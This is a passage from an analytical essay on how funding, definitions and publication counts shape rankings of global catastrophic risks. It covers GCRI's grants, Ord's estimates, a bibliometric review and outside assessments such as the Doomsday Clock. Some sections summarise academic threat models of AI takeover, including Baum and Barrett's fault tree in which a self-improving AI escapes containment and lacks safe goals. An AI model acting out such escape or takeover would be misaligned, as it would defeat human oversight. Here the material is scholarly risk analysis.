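Baum's list of grants is selective. It shows $397,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by 2022, about $50,000 less than the EA Forum page does.

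GCRI's early grants were often for subjects that its later papers covered. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute's grant competition paid GCRI to evaluate safe ways of developing superintelligence, and in 2017 Barrett and Baum published a model of how superintelligence might cause a catastrophe. Also in 2015, the Global Challenges Foundation paid for an initial assessment of the probability and impact of nuclear war. GCRI published models of both in 2018, and the probability model covers 14 scenarios and 60 historical incidents. Baum's list doesn't link grants to papers, but the subjects are too similar for the overlap to be a coincidence.

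After that, GCRI's largest supporter was Gordon Irlam, a private donor with a charitable foundation in his name. He made six of the grants on Baum's list, worth $975,000, which is more than half of all the GCRI money there. All six have AI in the title. In GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* (2021) the institute wrote that its research had "concentrated heavily on AI, thanks to funding from Gordon Irlam". All nine publications it reported that year were on AI. (Baum's CV also has a paper on asteroid defence from January 2021, so the concentration was not quite complete.)

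Four of the nine AI publications were also about the environment or the moral standing of nonhumans, including one on how AI systems in farming could make food production more fragile. The others covered certification, corporate governance, and cooperation between AI developers, or surveyed projects trying to build human-level AI. A climate researcher and an environmental ethicist had found ways to pursue their old interests within a subject that a donor would fund.

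Baum's list for 2021 shows that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave more than Irlam. Its grants have no project title, which suggests that GCRI was free to choose how to spend them. GCRI said that increased funding let it hire Andrea Owe, an ethicist who had earlier worked on outer space, and all three of her publications that year were about AI. So at least some of the interest in AI may have been GCRI's own. But the fund's money came from Jaan Tallinn, and an institute hoping for another grant from him had a reason to keep working on AI.

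The pattern did not hold in 2022. GCRI's *2022 Annual Report* (2022) again said that the institute's research had focused heavily on AI because of Irlam's support, but none of the nine publications it listed was mainly about AI. Their topics included natural hazards, refuges from pandemics, climate change and the ethics of space, and two were responses to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Publishing delays may account for part of the mismatch, since some of the AI projects were due to continue into 2023.

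By 2023 only the two founders of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute were left. The institute reported two publications, one on policies that protect against many hazards at once and the other on nuclear winter as a threat to public health. It planned to do more public outreach, because the field had grown mostly in research, which other groups could now do. This plan divides labour between groups by kind of work rather than by risk.

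GCRI returned to AI in 2024 as one of several interests. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2024) lists two papers on AI alongside one on climate change, one on the value of diversity, and a survey of 168 scientists about the origin of COVID-19. Since then Baum has written mostly about American politics. He thinks weak democracy and corruption make every catastrophic risk harder to address, and that experts like him have contributed to the problem by advising officials directly and leaving citizens out. His other recent work includes a symposium on world peace and a report with four colleagues on how militaries affect global risks. Only three of the 17 items from 2025 and 2026 are mainly about AI.

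### Baum's view of AI

Baum takes the danger from AI seriously without putting it first. His work with Barrett on superintelligence uses a fault tree, a diagram engineers draw to show which failures would have to coincide for an accident to happen. It covers an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it can take over the world. Catastrophe requires all of the following:

- superintelligence is physically possible;
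- somebody builds an AI that begins to improve itself;
- attempts to contain it fail;
- its designers fail to give it safe goals;
- it doesn't adopt safe goals by itself;
- nothing deters it from acting.

To get the overall probability, an analyst multiplies the probabilities of the conditions, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The result is about 53% if each probability is 90%, and less than 2% if each is 50%. These inputs are only illustrations, but they show how two careful people could use the same model and rank AI very differently. Baum and Barrett expected any numbers from the model to be uncertain.

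When large language models became prominent, Baum assessed whether they could take over. In a 2024 paper, he judged that the models of the time fell short on all seven of his criteria for takeover, though he wanted future models monitored. AI has advanced a great deal since, so we can't assume the same is true of current systems. In 2025 he gave another reason to doubt that language models could take over, the theory that they work through "bags of heuristics", or collections of separate rules of thumb. By July 2026 Baum still thought an imminent takeover unlikely, but he found the remaining uncertainty worrying. That month he gave climate change, nuclear war and runaway AI, in that order, as examples of extreme catastrophe, but he didn't present the list as a ranking.

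He has also argued for taking other dangers more seriously. In a paper on natural hazards, he disputed earlier studies that had found the risk from them to be small. The FHI calculation from humanity's long survival is about extinction, but humans, who survived ice ages as scattered bands, could still lose their civilisation to a volcanic eruption. In 2024 he argued that climate change should count as a global catastrophic risk because its worst effects are so uncertain. In a 2022 review of Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, published while GCRI had a grant for AI projects, he praised the book's scholarship but criticised Ord for concentrating only on the most extreme scenarios and trusting too much in civilisation's resilience.

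### What changed with the money

The grants almost certainly changed GCRI's portfolio. Of the publications in the table, AI was the main subject of none of the 18 from before 2017, 20 of the 30 from 2017 to 2021, and 5 of the 33 since then. The rise came after the first AI grant, and GCRI itself said it concentrated on AI because of Irlam's funding. Growing interest in AI across the field could explain the rise equally well, but not the fall, because AI became far more capable and more widely discussed after 2022, while GCRI was turning to other subjects.

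But the fall may have other causes. Four people left in four years, and the war in Ukraine gave Baum an urgent reason to write about nuclear weapons. He may also have felt less needed on AI once so many others were working on it. Many of the recent items are short commentaries, which are quicker to write than the journal articles that made up most of the 2021 list, so the percentages exaggerate how far his effort shifted.

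There is no sign that the Irlam grants changed Baum's ranking of the risks. He declined to name a leading risk in 2015, before the grants, and still hadn't named one by 2026, after the last one he lists. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because GCRI had no completed ranking for a donor to alter, and Baum's private opinion might have changed without showing in his published work.

It is also possible that GCRI sought AI grants because it already thought AI was important. The 2011 paper supports this, as does a 2013 article in which Baum discussed whether AI was the defining issue for humanity. But he had also written about nuclear war, climate change and contact with extraterrestrials. His earlier interest explains why he was willing to study AI, but not why AI took over the whole list in 2021. The grants explain that better. Irlam seems to have chosen one of GCRI's existing interests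 and expanded it, without having to persuade anyone.

We can't tell from one institute how often this happens. Nobody assigned GCRI's donors at random, and in an organisation this small, one resignation can change the list of publications as much as a grant can. But one clear case shows that an institute can publish only on AI for a year without its leaders ranking AI first. That is a reason to give less weight to similar lists from other institutes that depend on a few donors.

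Money for AI affected careers as well as papers. In 2021 Barrett used Irlam's funding to start advising the US government's standards agency on its framework for managing AI risk. The work went well and attracted more money. He continued it at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative while remaining at GCRI. In late 2024 he left GCRI's core team for a job at the Department of Homeland Security.

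Baum was then the only member left, and he considered closing the institute. He wrote that GCRI had worked in a "siloed environment", where people were more interested in specific risks than in GCRI's work across all of them. If funders preferred specialists, that would have kept an institute like his small, whatever its staff believed about AI. But Baum took full responsibility for the institute's size and said there was a lot it could have done differently.

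## How definitions and publications rank the risks

Baum has never named a leading risk. Anyone who does must first decide what counts as a risk, and that decision alone can put AI at the top of the list or well below it. Counting publications instead of opinions has the same problem, because someone still has to choose the search terms.

### One pair of hazards, two rankings

In 2002, Bostrom defined existential risk as covering extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. In 2013 he reworded the second part to refer to humanity's potential for "desirable future development". Cremer and Kemp list the four kinds of failure he distinguished in 2013. Humanity might die out before it reaches technological maturity, by which he meant the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. It might survive but never reach maturity, because civilisation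 collapses for good, keeps collapsing or stops advancing. It might reach maturity in a way that is flawed beyond repair, or reach it but come to ruin before making full use of it.

Deciding which futures are "desirable" requires a judgement that evidence can't settle. Suppose a world government ends war and disease, forbids all dissent and lasts a million years. Someone who values freedom above all would call that an existential catastrophe, but someone who values peace might not. They would disagree about how dangerous surveillance technology is, even if they agreed on everything it could do.

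Bostrom and Ćirković's 2008 definition of global catastrophic risk is much broader, covering any risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale, whether or not people recover. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) calls it the most widely cited definition and perhaps the vaguest. Other researchers use a threshold of a tenth of humanity, which makes the definition precise enough to calculate with.

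In an invented example, a crop disease has a 10% chance of causing a worldwide famine this century, and a laboratory accident has a 1% chance of happening. If the famine happened, it would have a 0.1% chance of killing everybody. For the accident, that chance would be 80%. If either happened without killing everybody, it would kill a tenth of humanity.

| What we measure | Famine | Accident | Which comes first |
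|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies | 10% | 1% | Famine, by 10 to 1 |
| Chance that everybody dies | 0.01% | 0.8% | Accident, by 80 to 1 |
| Expected deaths in a population of 8 billion | about 81 million | about 66 million | Famine, narrowly |

The famine is the greater global catastrophic risk, and the accident is the greater existential risk. For people who count only those alive today, the two hazards are nearly equal, as the last row shows. A longtermist would also count everyone who might have lived afterwards, which makes the accident far worse.

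The ranking also depends on whether survivors recover. Both of Bostrom's definitions include cases where humanity survives but never recovers, so the famine becomes the greater existential risk if the chance that survivors never rebuild is above about 8%, since 10% of 8% is 0.8%, the accident's figure. Bostrom thought recovery from most disasters likely, while Baum and Barrett were much less sure. They could therefore use the same definition and rank the two hazards differently. There is very little evidence to settle the disagreement, because no global civilisation has ever collapsed.

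Like the famine, most natural hazards would leave some survivors. The argument in Baum's *Assessing natural global catastrophic risks* (2022) for taking these hazards seriously therefore depends largely on counting disasters that don't kill everyone.

### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord published the best-known ranking in *The Precipice* in 2020. He estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, within the next hundred years.

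| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Ord warned that any of these estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if he overestimated the risk from AI by a factor of three and underestimated the risk from nuclear war by the same factor, AI would still be about eleven times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe.

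A change of definition could remove AI's lead. Suppose that one in a hundred nuclear wars that kill at least a tenth of humanity also permanently destroys our prospects. Ord's 1 in 1,000 would then imply a 1 in 10 chance of a war on that scale, the same as his figure for AI. If the proportion is one in five hundred, nuclear war moves well ahead, and if it is one in twenty, AI stays in front. Counting AI disasters from which people recover would also raise AI's figure. We can't tell from Ord's table alone which danger is the greatest global catastrophic risk, and a disarmament campaigner who puts nuclear war first may accept all his numbers.

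Ord worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, so his estimates aren't independent of the institute's view. They show how one well-informed person inside the network saw the dangers in 2020, before the rapid progress in AI of the past few years.

### Splitting a risk into its parts

Jehn and colleagues call *The Precipice* one of the clearest examples of an older approach that considers the large hazards one at a time. They contrast it with work by researchers such as Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, who argued in 2018 for dividing a risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, as disaster scholars do. Later versions of this framework add response, meaning what people do about the danger, including steps that make matters worse.

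Dividing risks this way makes it hard to say which is largest. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a huge eruption this century, a 50% chance that harvests would then fail worldwide, and a 50% chance that governments would then fail to share the remaining food. The chance of mass starvation is 2% × 50% × 50%, or 0.5%. The starvation requires all three, so we could list the full 0.5% under "fragile harvests" or "failure to share food" as well as under "volcanoes". If we listed it under all three, their shares would add up to 300% of the risk.

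If a nuclear war also has a 1% chance of starving people by the same route, the eruption and the war together have a probability of about 1.5%. Both disasters require the fragile food supply, so it accounts for more of the risk than either one, though it wouldn't appear on a list of hazards like Ord's.

Avin and colleagues' 2018 scheme sorts catastrophes by the system they damage and the way the harm spreads. Weaponised AI is one of their eight examples, along with asteroid impacts, ecosystem collapse and the sudden end of a project to cool the planet artificially. They can use the scheme to describe how such a disaster would unfold without having to say which of the eight is worst.

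AI risk is especially hard to categorize. Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen argued in 2022 that the AI systems of the time could make pandemics, climate change and nuclear war more dangerous by weakening cybersecurity and increasing political tension, even though the systems weren't an existential risk in themselves. If an AI-forged video started a nuclear war, an analyst could count the war under AI, nuclear weapons or poor communication between governments.

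We could still rank the hazards by how far the total risk would fall if that hazard alone disappeared. The shares would still add up to more than 100%, but the order would be meaningful. It could change if people built grain stores or signed treaties.

If a superintelligence could get around any defence, nearly all the risk would come from the hazard, and human vulnerability and response would make little difference to the outcome. Researchers who expect such a machine therefore have less use for separating hazards from vulnerabilities and responses than researchers who expect AI to do harm through weak institutions. So a group's preference for studying vulnerabilities may already reflect a view about how dangerous AI is.

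### What Jehn and colleagues counted

Definitions show how a ranking could come about. To see what researchers study, Jehn and colleagues analysed the field's publications statistically, in what they describe as its first systematic bibliometric review. On 3 July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, for "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in titles, abstracts and, where available, full texts. The search returned 3,437 documents.

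The documents were sorted by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. A shared reference counts for less if many other documents cite it. Suppose two papers both cite Bostrom's 2002 article, which 200 documents in the set cite, and a study of volcanic ash, which only four cite. The article adds 1/200 to the link between the papers and the study adds 1/4, or fifty times as much. Obscure references get more weight because two papers that rely on the same one probably have a subject in common, which is less likely if they share only a famous founding text.

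A computer program then looked for clusters of closely linked documents. The researchers discarded documents that shared very few or no references with the main group. Each researcher read the titles and abstracts in every cluster and independently described its subject, and then they agreed on names. They voted to remove eight clusters that had little to do with the field, such as ones where "existential risk" referred to a person's illness, and later dropped three small ones. That left 1,105 documents in ten clusters, just under a third of the original set.

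| Cluster | Typical subjects | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Definitions, classifications, duties to future people | References overlap strongly with the AI cluster's |
| Artificial intelligence | Extinction scenarios, near-term harms, the moral status of digital minds | Main subject |
| Climate change | Routes from warming to catastrophe, security, dangers of cooling the planet artificially | Little |
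| Governance | Global institutions, innovation, control of geoengineering | A proposed treaty to keep superintelligence out of war |
| Pandemics | Lessons of COVID-19, diseases that spread from animals | AI as a help and a danger in public health |
| Transhumanism | Making people more moral, extending life | Artificial minds that might outlast humanity |
| Global resilience and food security | Food after an eruption or nuclear war, island refuges | Little |
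| Risk management and mitigation | Cascading failures, supply chains | One technological risk among several |
| Reasoning and risk | Biases, judgement about rare events | The danger most often discussed, with other technologies |
| Emerging biotechnologies | Synthetic biology, artificial life | Combined with the life sciences |

The literature grew from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. It shrank in 2020, when papers on pandemics increased and every other cluster stayed level or declined. Jehn and colleagues think researchers may have turned to COVID-19, either by writing about it or by helping with the response.

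AI receives the most attention, usually about a quarter of each year's publications, and climate change is a close second. Nuclear war, asteroids and ecosystem collapse have no clusters of their own. The lack of one for ecosystem collapse surprised the reviewers more, because ecologists have studied such collapses for decades and the possible damage is enormous.

With a quarter of the literature in the review, AI has a modest lead over the other risks. It had received a much larger share, 59%, of the money that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, had granted for catastrophic risks by the end of 2021. The review's figure is closer to AI's share of CSER's publications in 2019 and early 2020, which was about a fifth.

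The papers on AI also come from many different authors, whereas a small group wrote most of the documents in the foundations and food clusters. Baum and David Denkenberger have published the most documents overall, and most of the other prolific authors work on food security. The spread of authors in the AI cluster is mild evidence that interest in AI reached well beyond the first institutes, but those authors may have learned the subject from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which has more citations than any of the founding texts.

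### A search with the founders' words

Both search terms became established through Bostrom's work, so a search for them mainly finds people he influenced, directly or indirectly. The search is useful for finding the field he helped to start, but it is a poor guide to what researchers from other intellectual backgrounds think.

A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion could be. If there were 200 papers on catastrophic AI and 2,000 on nuclear war, and 60% of the AI papers but 1% of the nuclear papers used one of the two terms, the search would find 120 papers on AI and 20 on nuclear war. AI would appear six times as popular, even though there were ten times as many papers on nuclear war.

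A similar effect probably explains the missing nuclear cluster. Scholars have studied nuclear war as a subject of its own since 1945 without needing Bostrom's vocabulary. Jehn and colleagues think this long history is likely why the search missed so much of the work on nuclear winter, including recent simulations of the climate and food supply after a war. One of Jehn's own papers, on growing seaweed to feed people after a nuclear war, uses neither term and isn't in the set. The reviewers conclude that scholars are more likely to connect the field's vocabulary with catastrophes they have discussed mainly in the past two decades, such as AI.

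The clustering again favoured documents from the same intellectual tradition. About half of the original documents dropped out because their references barely overlapped with the main group's. This step would have excluded a philosopher's work on human extinction if it came from a separate tradition and cited different sources. Some documents may have dropped out only because OpenAlex had a faulty list of their references. The reviewers looked through the discarded documents by hand and discuss the relevant ones, but these aren't among the 1,105. Many of them criticise the field. *Democratising Risk*, the best-known argument against the founders' influence, is one of those left out of the main sample, although Kemp, who co-wrote it, also co-wrote the review.

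But the search also missed work on AI. Researchers post much of the technical work on controlling advanced AI on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, and OpenAlex doesn't include forum posts. In an earlier survey, Jan Kirchner and colleagues found that only a small fraction of this work had appeared in ordinary academic outlets. Counting the posts would increase both AI's share of the field and the share written by people close to effective altruism and the rationalist community. The review probably overstates how much scholars in general write about AI compared with nuclear war, and understates how much of the network's own research is about AI.

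Definitions affect these counts too. "Existential risk" has many meanings outside the field, and the review recommends "global catastrophic risk" because it is far less ambiguous. Most papers in the AI cluster use "existential risk", so a search for "global catastrophic risk" alone would probably find proportionally less about AI.

Climate change may also rank second partly because "existential" is used loosely. Only two documents in the climate cluster discuss what an existential risk from warming would be. In one, Christian Huggel and colleagues define it as a threat to the survival and basic needs of an individual, a community, a country or humanity as a whole. The threat of an island state disappearing under the sea fits that definition, though Bostrom would not have counted it. In the other, Yangyang Xu and Veerabhadran Ramanathan use temperature alone, classing warming of more than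 3°C as catastrophic and more than 5°C as beyond catastrophic. Similarly, most papers in the pandemic cluster use "existential risk" only to mean something very dangerous.

However, the climate cluster leaves out nearly all climate science. Jehn and colleagues say it mostly represents their own field thinking about climate change, and much less climate researchers thinking about global catastrophe. It also omits important work from climate economics, such as the 2006 Stern Review for the British government, which discussed human extinction when deciding how much weight to give the future. Climate change's close second place therefore reflects this field's priorities and can't be used to infer whether climate scientists think warming is more or less dangerous than AI.

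Searching for other words produces a different order. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson searched the United Nations' digital library for mentions of existential hazards and found that 69% concerned nuclear war. The other hazards came up rarely or not at all. Both counts depend heavily on who was writing and why. The UN has worked on nuclear disarmament since its founding, so its documents are no more neutral a sample than Bostrom's readers.

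### Papers are not votes

Even a perfect sample of papers wouldn't show how their authors rank the risks, because a program that groups documents by their references ignores their conclusions. The program put *The Precipice* in the cluster on food security, although Ord gives AI the highest probability of any risk in the book.

A paper by two economists, Noy and Uher, is in that cluster as well. They compared solar flares, supervolcanoes, deadly pandemics and AI, and *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse*, a summary of their study, reports that AI most likely poses the highest risk of the four. Anyone who counted by cluster would record both works as interest in food, though their authors put AI first. (Noy and Uher's comparison doesn't include nuclear war or climate change, so AI had fewer rivals than on Ord's list.)

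The AI cluster has the opposite problem. It includes papers by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, by Ćirković and by Karen Asp that dispute the arguments for existential risk from AI and favour attention to other dangers, such as biotechnology or nuclear weapons. Other papers in the cluster are about legal personhood for machines, or about bias and error in systems governments already use. All of these papers add to AI's lead. A quarter of the literature is about AI, which is compatible with most of those authors putting AI first, and also with a large minority thinking the danger is overblown.

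Of the review's nine authors, two work at ALLFED and three at CSER. Open Philanthropy paid for the research, and Baum and Denkenberger, the two most prolific authors the review identified, commented on drafts. People who study food and climate have an interest in showing that AI gets too much attention, while Open Philanthropy, which had made AI its largest programme in this area, had the opposite interest. The team published its code and data, but an anonymous referee who liked the methods noted that other researchers would be unlikely to get exactly the same clusters, because so much depended on how people read and labelled the documents.

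A larger sample from the same network doesn't help much either. Jehn and colleagues say the growth they found also appears in a separate bibliography of papers that researchers tagged by hand as relevant. CSER runs that bibliography, according to a blog post on the 25 researchers with the most papers in it. It is a reasonable check on the field's growth, since people screened out the irrelevant papers, but not on the field's choice of subjects.

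### An argument about origins

Jehn, Engler and colleagues also disagreed with a referee about why AI comes first, and the journal published the exchange. In the first draft of their review, *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* (2024), they wrote that the dominance of AI was probably due to the origin of the field, "which started out with a focus on risks from advanced AI".

A second anonymous referee, commenting on the journal's discussion page for *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, called the claim interesting but potentially misleading. The referee pointed out that the 2002 paper has one paragraph on AI, and that the 2008 book has one chapter focused on AI and much more on nuclear and natural dangers. The referee thought the field's deeper roots were in the fear of nuclear war and that the focus on AI "came later, after studying the topic more". The referee also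 thought recent progress made that focus very unlikely to change.

The authors made some concessions in their revised text, tracing the field's origin to concerns about nuclear war and accepting that Bostrom mentioned AI only in passing in 2002. They still gave history as the likely explanation but shifted it to a later period, writing that much of the early work under the name of existential risk gave major attention to AI and that this had intensified over time. They also removed a sentence that named Bostrom and Baum as early scholars who considered AI a serious threat, and wrote instead that many early scholars were particularly interested in it.

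The referee was right about the earliest texts. But "after studying the topic more" is a claim about why researchers changed their minds, and counting paragraphs can't support it. They might have studied AI more because the evidence for the danger was good, or because Tallinn, Yudkowsky and other early supporters cared about it. The revised version fits both explanations, so it is less informative than the draft.

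The review's data complicate the claim that attention to AI has intensified. Papers on foundations and governance were more dominant between 2000 and 2010. Since then the proportions of the clusters have stayed fairly similar, except that governance declined, food security appeared in 2015 and pandemic papers surged in 2020. The number of AI papers must have grown, because the whole literature did, but AI's share apparently changed little. That share should have been high from the start if the field had merely inherited its subject, and should have kept rising if everyone were turning to AI because of the evidence, so neither of these simpler explanations fits very well.

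The July 2024 search came too early to test the second possibility properly. Language models began to attract wide attention at the end of 2022, and a journal article can easily take a year or two to appear, so the search would have caught only the first responses. Repeating it today would be far more useful, especially if the new search separated newcomers from authors with earlier ties to the field's institutes.

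### Systemic risk and polycrisis

Some researchers study threats to the whole world without using either of Bostrom's terms. Systemic risk is the danger that trouble in one part of a connected system will spread until the system fails, as when the collapse of one bank brings down others. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. For example, a war might raise grain prices and cause riots in importing countries, and the governments that come to power as a result might refuse to cooperate on climate change or disease. Jehn and colleagues mention work by Miguel Centeno and colleagues on systemic risk and by Michael Lawrence and colleagues on polycrisis. Related research covers climate tipping points and sudden transitions in ecosystems.

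This work is a better source of outside opinion than the 1,105 documents because its concepts don't come from Bostrom. It offers a different way of choosing subjects. A researcher who follows harm from one system to another has no particular reason to begin with AI, and might begin with food, finance or energy. This literature isn't organised around AI, which suggests that studying global danger doesn't inevitably lead to the field's present priorities.

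It is weak evidence that AI is a lesser danger, though. Someone who studies how crises interact may never rank their causes, for the same reason that splitting a risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability makes ranking difficult. AI can also be prominent in such an account. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has argued for more attention to "accumulative" risk, in which AI gradually weakens institutions and creates vulnerabilities until society collapses permanently. In her account, AI could be the main cause of the collapse without taking over the world.

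The two literatures are starting to merge. In 2025 Constantin Arnscheidt of CSER and 11 co-authors published a paper on how failures in connected systems contribute to global catastrophic risk. Several co-authors also work at CSER, and another, Anders Sandberg, was formerly at FHI. Jehn and colleagues recommend more such connections, and they are probably right that both sides would learn from them. But every such paper makes the systemic-risk literature less useful as an independent check. If its researchers begin to write more about AI after reading Bostrom and Ord, we will face Galton's problem again, because it will be hard to tell whether they identified the danger independently.

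## Risk rankings made outside this network

One way around Galton's problem is to look at people who wrote before the network could influence them. Four well-known authors surveyed the dangers to humanity between 1996 and 2004, before effective altruism existed. Several established organisations also assess global risks today, though the network has reached most of them in some way.

### Four authors from before effective altruism

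In *The End of the World* (1996), the philosopher John Leslie estimated that humanity had roughly a 30% chance of dying out within five centuries. That figure covered all the dangers together, and he didn't rank them, but his first chapter was about war, pollution and disease. He discussed computers in the second chapter, "Other Dangers", along with nanotechnology and physics experiments. There he considered the roboticist Hans Moravec's prediction that intelligent machines would replace us, and asked whether that would be a loss if the machines weren't conscious.

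Leslie influenced Bostrom and took none of this from him. Bostrom's doctorate was partly about the "doomsday argument", which Leslie's book defends. According to this argument, we would be surprisingly early in human history if humanity had a very long future, so we should expect a shorter one.

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, ranked machines much higher. In his 2000 *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", he warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He thought all three were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in that their products might copy themselves. He had expected computers to stop getting faster around 2010. When he learned that molecular electronics might keep speeds rising until 2030, he concluded that people could build an intelligent robot by then.

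Joy also owed the most to the transhumanists. He traced his worry to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looked forward to merging with machines, and he quoted Moravec at length. Joy was a computer expert himself, so we can't attribute his conclusion to Kurzweil alone. But he took machine intelligence more seriously than the other authors did, and he got the idea from people whose writings also shaped Bostrom's circle.

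Martin Rees, later a founder of CSER, worried most about biology in *Our Final Century* (2003). He bet $1,000 that by 2020 a single act of bioterrorism or a biological accident would cause a million casualties. He treated superintelligent machines as a more distant possibility. In a passage that Beard and Bronson quote, he gave his general reason for looking at technology, which was that nature caused the worst disasters for most of history, but people directly caused the greatest catastrophes of the twentieth century.

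Richard Posner, an American judge and a pioneer of the economic analysis of law, came to the subject by reviewing Margaret Atwood's *Oryx and Crake*, a novel about an engineered plague. In *Catastrophe* (2004), he studied four dangers in detail: asteroid impacts, accidents at particle accelerators, global warming and bioterrorism. He discussed superintelligent robots only briefly. He used ordinary cost-benefit analysis. For example, if extinction would cost $600 trillion and an accelerator has a one in 10 million chance of causing it each year, the expected cost is $60 million a year, which we can compare with the value of the experiments. This method let Posner take extinction seriously without holding any view about space colonies or uploaded minds.

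None of the four put machine intelligence alone in first place. Neither did Bostrom in 2002, so his early list wasn't unusual for its time. The older books are better evidence of how AI came to be listed as a risk than of whether it belongs in its present position, because they were written about much weaker systems. Leslie and Joy both found the idea in Moravec, and Joy also found it in Kurzweil.

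The four are also not independent sources. Joy cited Leslie's 30%, Rees discussed both Leslie and Joy, and Posner had read Rees. They agree that new technologies deserve more attention than natural hazards, but reading one another may have made them more confident of this.

### Four present-day assessments

Today's organisations have seen far more capable AI. Four of them have compared several global dangers: the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the World Economic Forum, RAND and the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm. The Forum runs the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, and RAND is a research organisation that does much of its work for the American government.

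| Assessment | Who judges | Question | Period | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday Clock, 2026 | A board of specialists, after consulting prominent scientists and others | How close is the world to a catastrophe of its own making? | None stated | Discussed after nuclear weapons, climate change and biology |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | Over 1,300 survey respondents | How severe is the likely impact of each of 33 risks? | 2 and 10 years | 30th over 2 years, 5th over 10 |
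| RAND, 2024 | RAND researchers | How great are six catastrophic risks, and are they growing? | Mainly the next decade | One of four growing risks; no overall ranking |
| Global Challenges Foundation, 2015 | Two authors, one of them from FHI | How likely is each risk to end civilisation for good? | Mostly 100 years | Highest upper estimate |

Only the authors of the 2015 report asked directly about existential risk, and they were also the closest to the network.

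### The Doomsday Clock

The Science and Security Board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets the Doomsday Clock. The board grew out of the magazine's original 1945 board of directors, according to the *Bulletin*'s *Science and Security Board*. In January 2026 it moved the Clock to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest ever. Its statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), discusses nuclear weapons first, then climate change, biology and AI. The board didn't call this order a ranking, but in *It is still three minutes to midnight* (2016) it had called nuclear weapons and climate change humanity's two most pressing existential threats.

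The board's worries about AI differ from Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's. It fears that AI will help someone design a new pathogen, flood the public with false information, or mislead the commanders of nuclear forces. *Disruptive technologies* (2026), a longer companion text from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, mentions a recent statement by the head of US Strategic Command that AI might be part of the systems that inform a decision to use nuclear weapons, but that a human would always make the final decision. The board thought that even then, relying too heavily on systems nobody can inspect would be dangerous. Neither text describes an AI that escapes human control.

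The board does consider speculative dangers, so neglect of them can't explain this. The same statement warns about "mirror life", bacteria that scientists might one day build from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules. The board described these bacteria as a potentially existential threat because they might evade natural controls and spread through every ecosystem. So its members will discuss an unprecedented catastrophe when biologists explain how it could happen.

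They explained their doubts about AI most fully two years earlier, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A moment of historic danger* (2024). They noted that systems such as GPT-4 had led some respected experts to worry about existential risk, but called the point "highly contested". In their view, AI can do physical harm only if it is linked to something that acts on the physical world. If somebody connected ChatGPT to a nuclear launch button, they argued, the danger to humanity would come from the nuclear weapons, not from AI.

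An AI could easily meet the requirement of a physical link, because computers already control factories and power grids, and it could pay or persuade people to act for it. The second part of the argument is only about how risks are classified. The board would count a nuclear war started by a faulty AI under nuclear weapons, while Ord or Bostrom might count it under AI, which could partly explain why their rankings differ.

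The board may also put nuclear war first partly out of habit, because it began with a focus on the atomic bomb and still recruits many nuclear experts. In 2018, at least ten of its 14 members worked mainly on nuclear matters or the climate.

The magazine also has ties to the network. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Annual Report 2018* lists both Rees and Jaan Tallinn among the 35 members of the Board of Sponsors, which the Clock's setters consult each year. Tallinn was still a sponsor in November 2025, when he spoke at the magazine's main fundraising evening, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. The evening's subject was AI as an existential risk. A Google vice-president, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, was also on the programme, so the audience heard more than one side of the argument.

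In 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* a grant of $315,975 for articles about how AI developers gain power over politics, information and the military (Future of Life Institute, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2025). That is about three-quarters of the $418,480 in foundation grants that the magazine recorded for the year to June 2024 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *2024 Annual Report*). Before the grant, Rachel Bronson, the magazine's departing president, had written that a major funder's priorities had changed and that the *Bulletin* would have to replace the lost support.

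The grant may well lead to more articles on AI, but it can't explain why AI is part of the Clock. The board was already warning about AI in January 2016, when the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations were more typical of the magazine's large donors. Its main concern then was robotic weapons. Six months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter against such weapons, signed by thousands of AI researchers and by Stephen Hawking, a *Bulletin* sponsor. The letter may have contributed to the board's concern, but the board had worked on arms control for decades and had its own reasons to take an interest in new weapons.

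### The World Economic Forum's survey

The World Economic Forum surveys a much larger and more varied group. *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) draws on the views of more than 1,300 people found through the Forum's contacts in business, government, universities and charities. They ranked AI fifth among risks over the next ten years, after extreme weather, biodiversity loss, critical changes to the Earth's natural systems, and misinformation. They ranked it only 30th over the next two years, according to Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026* (2026).

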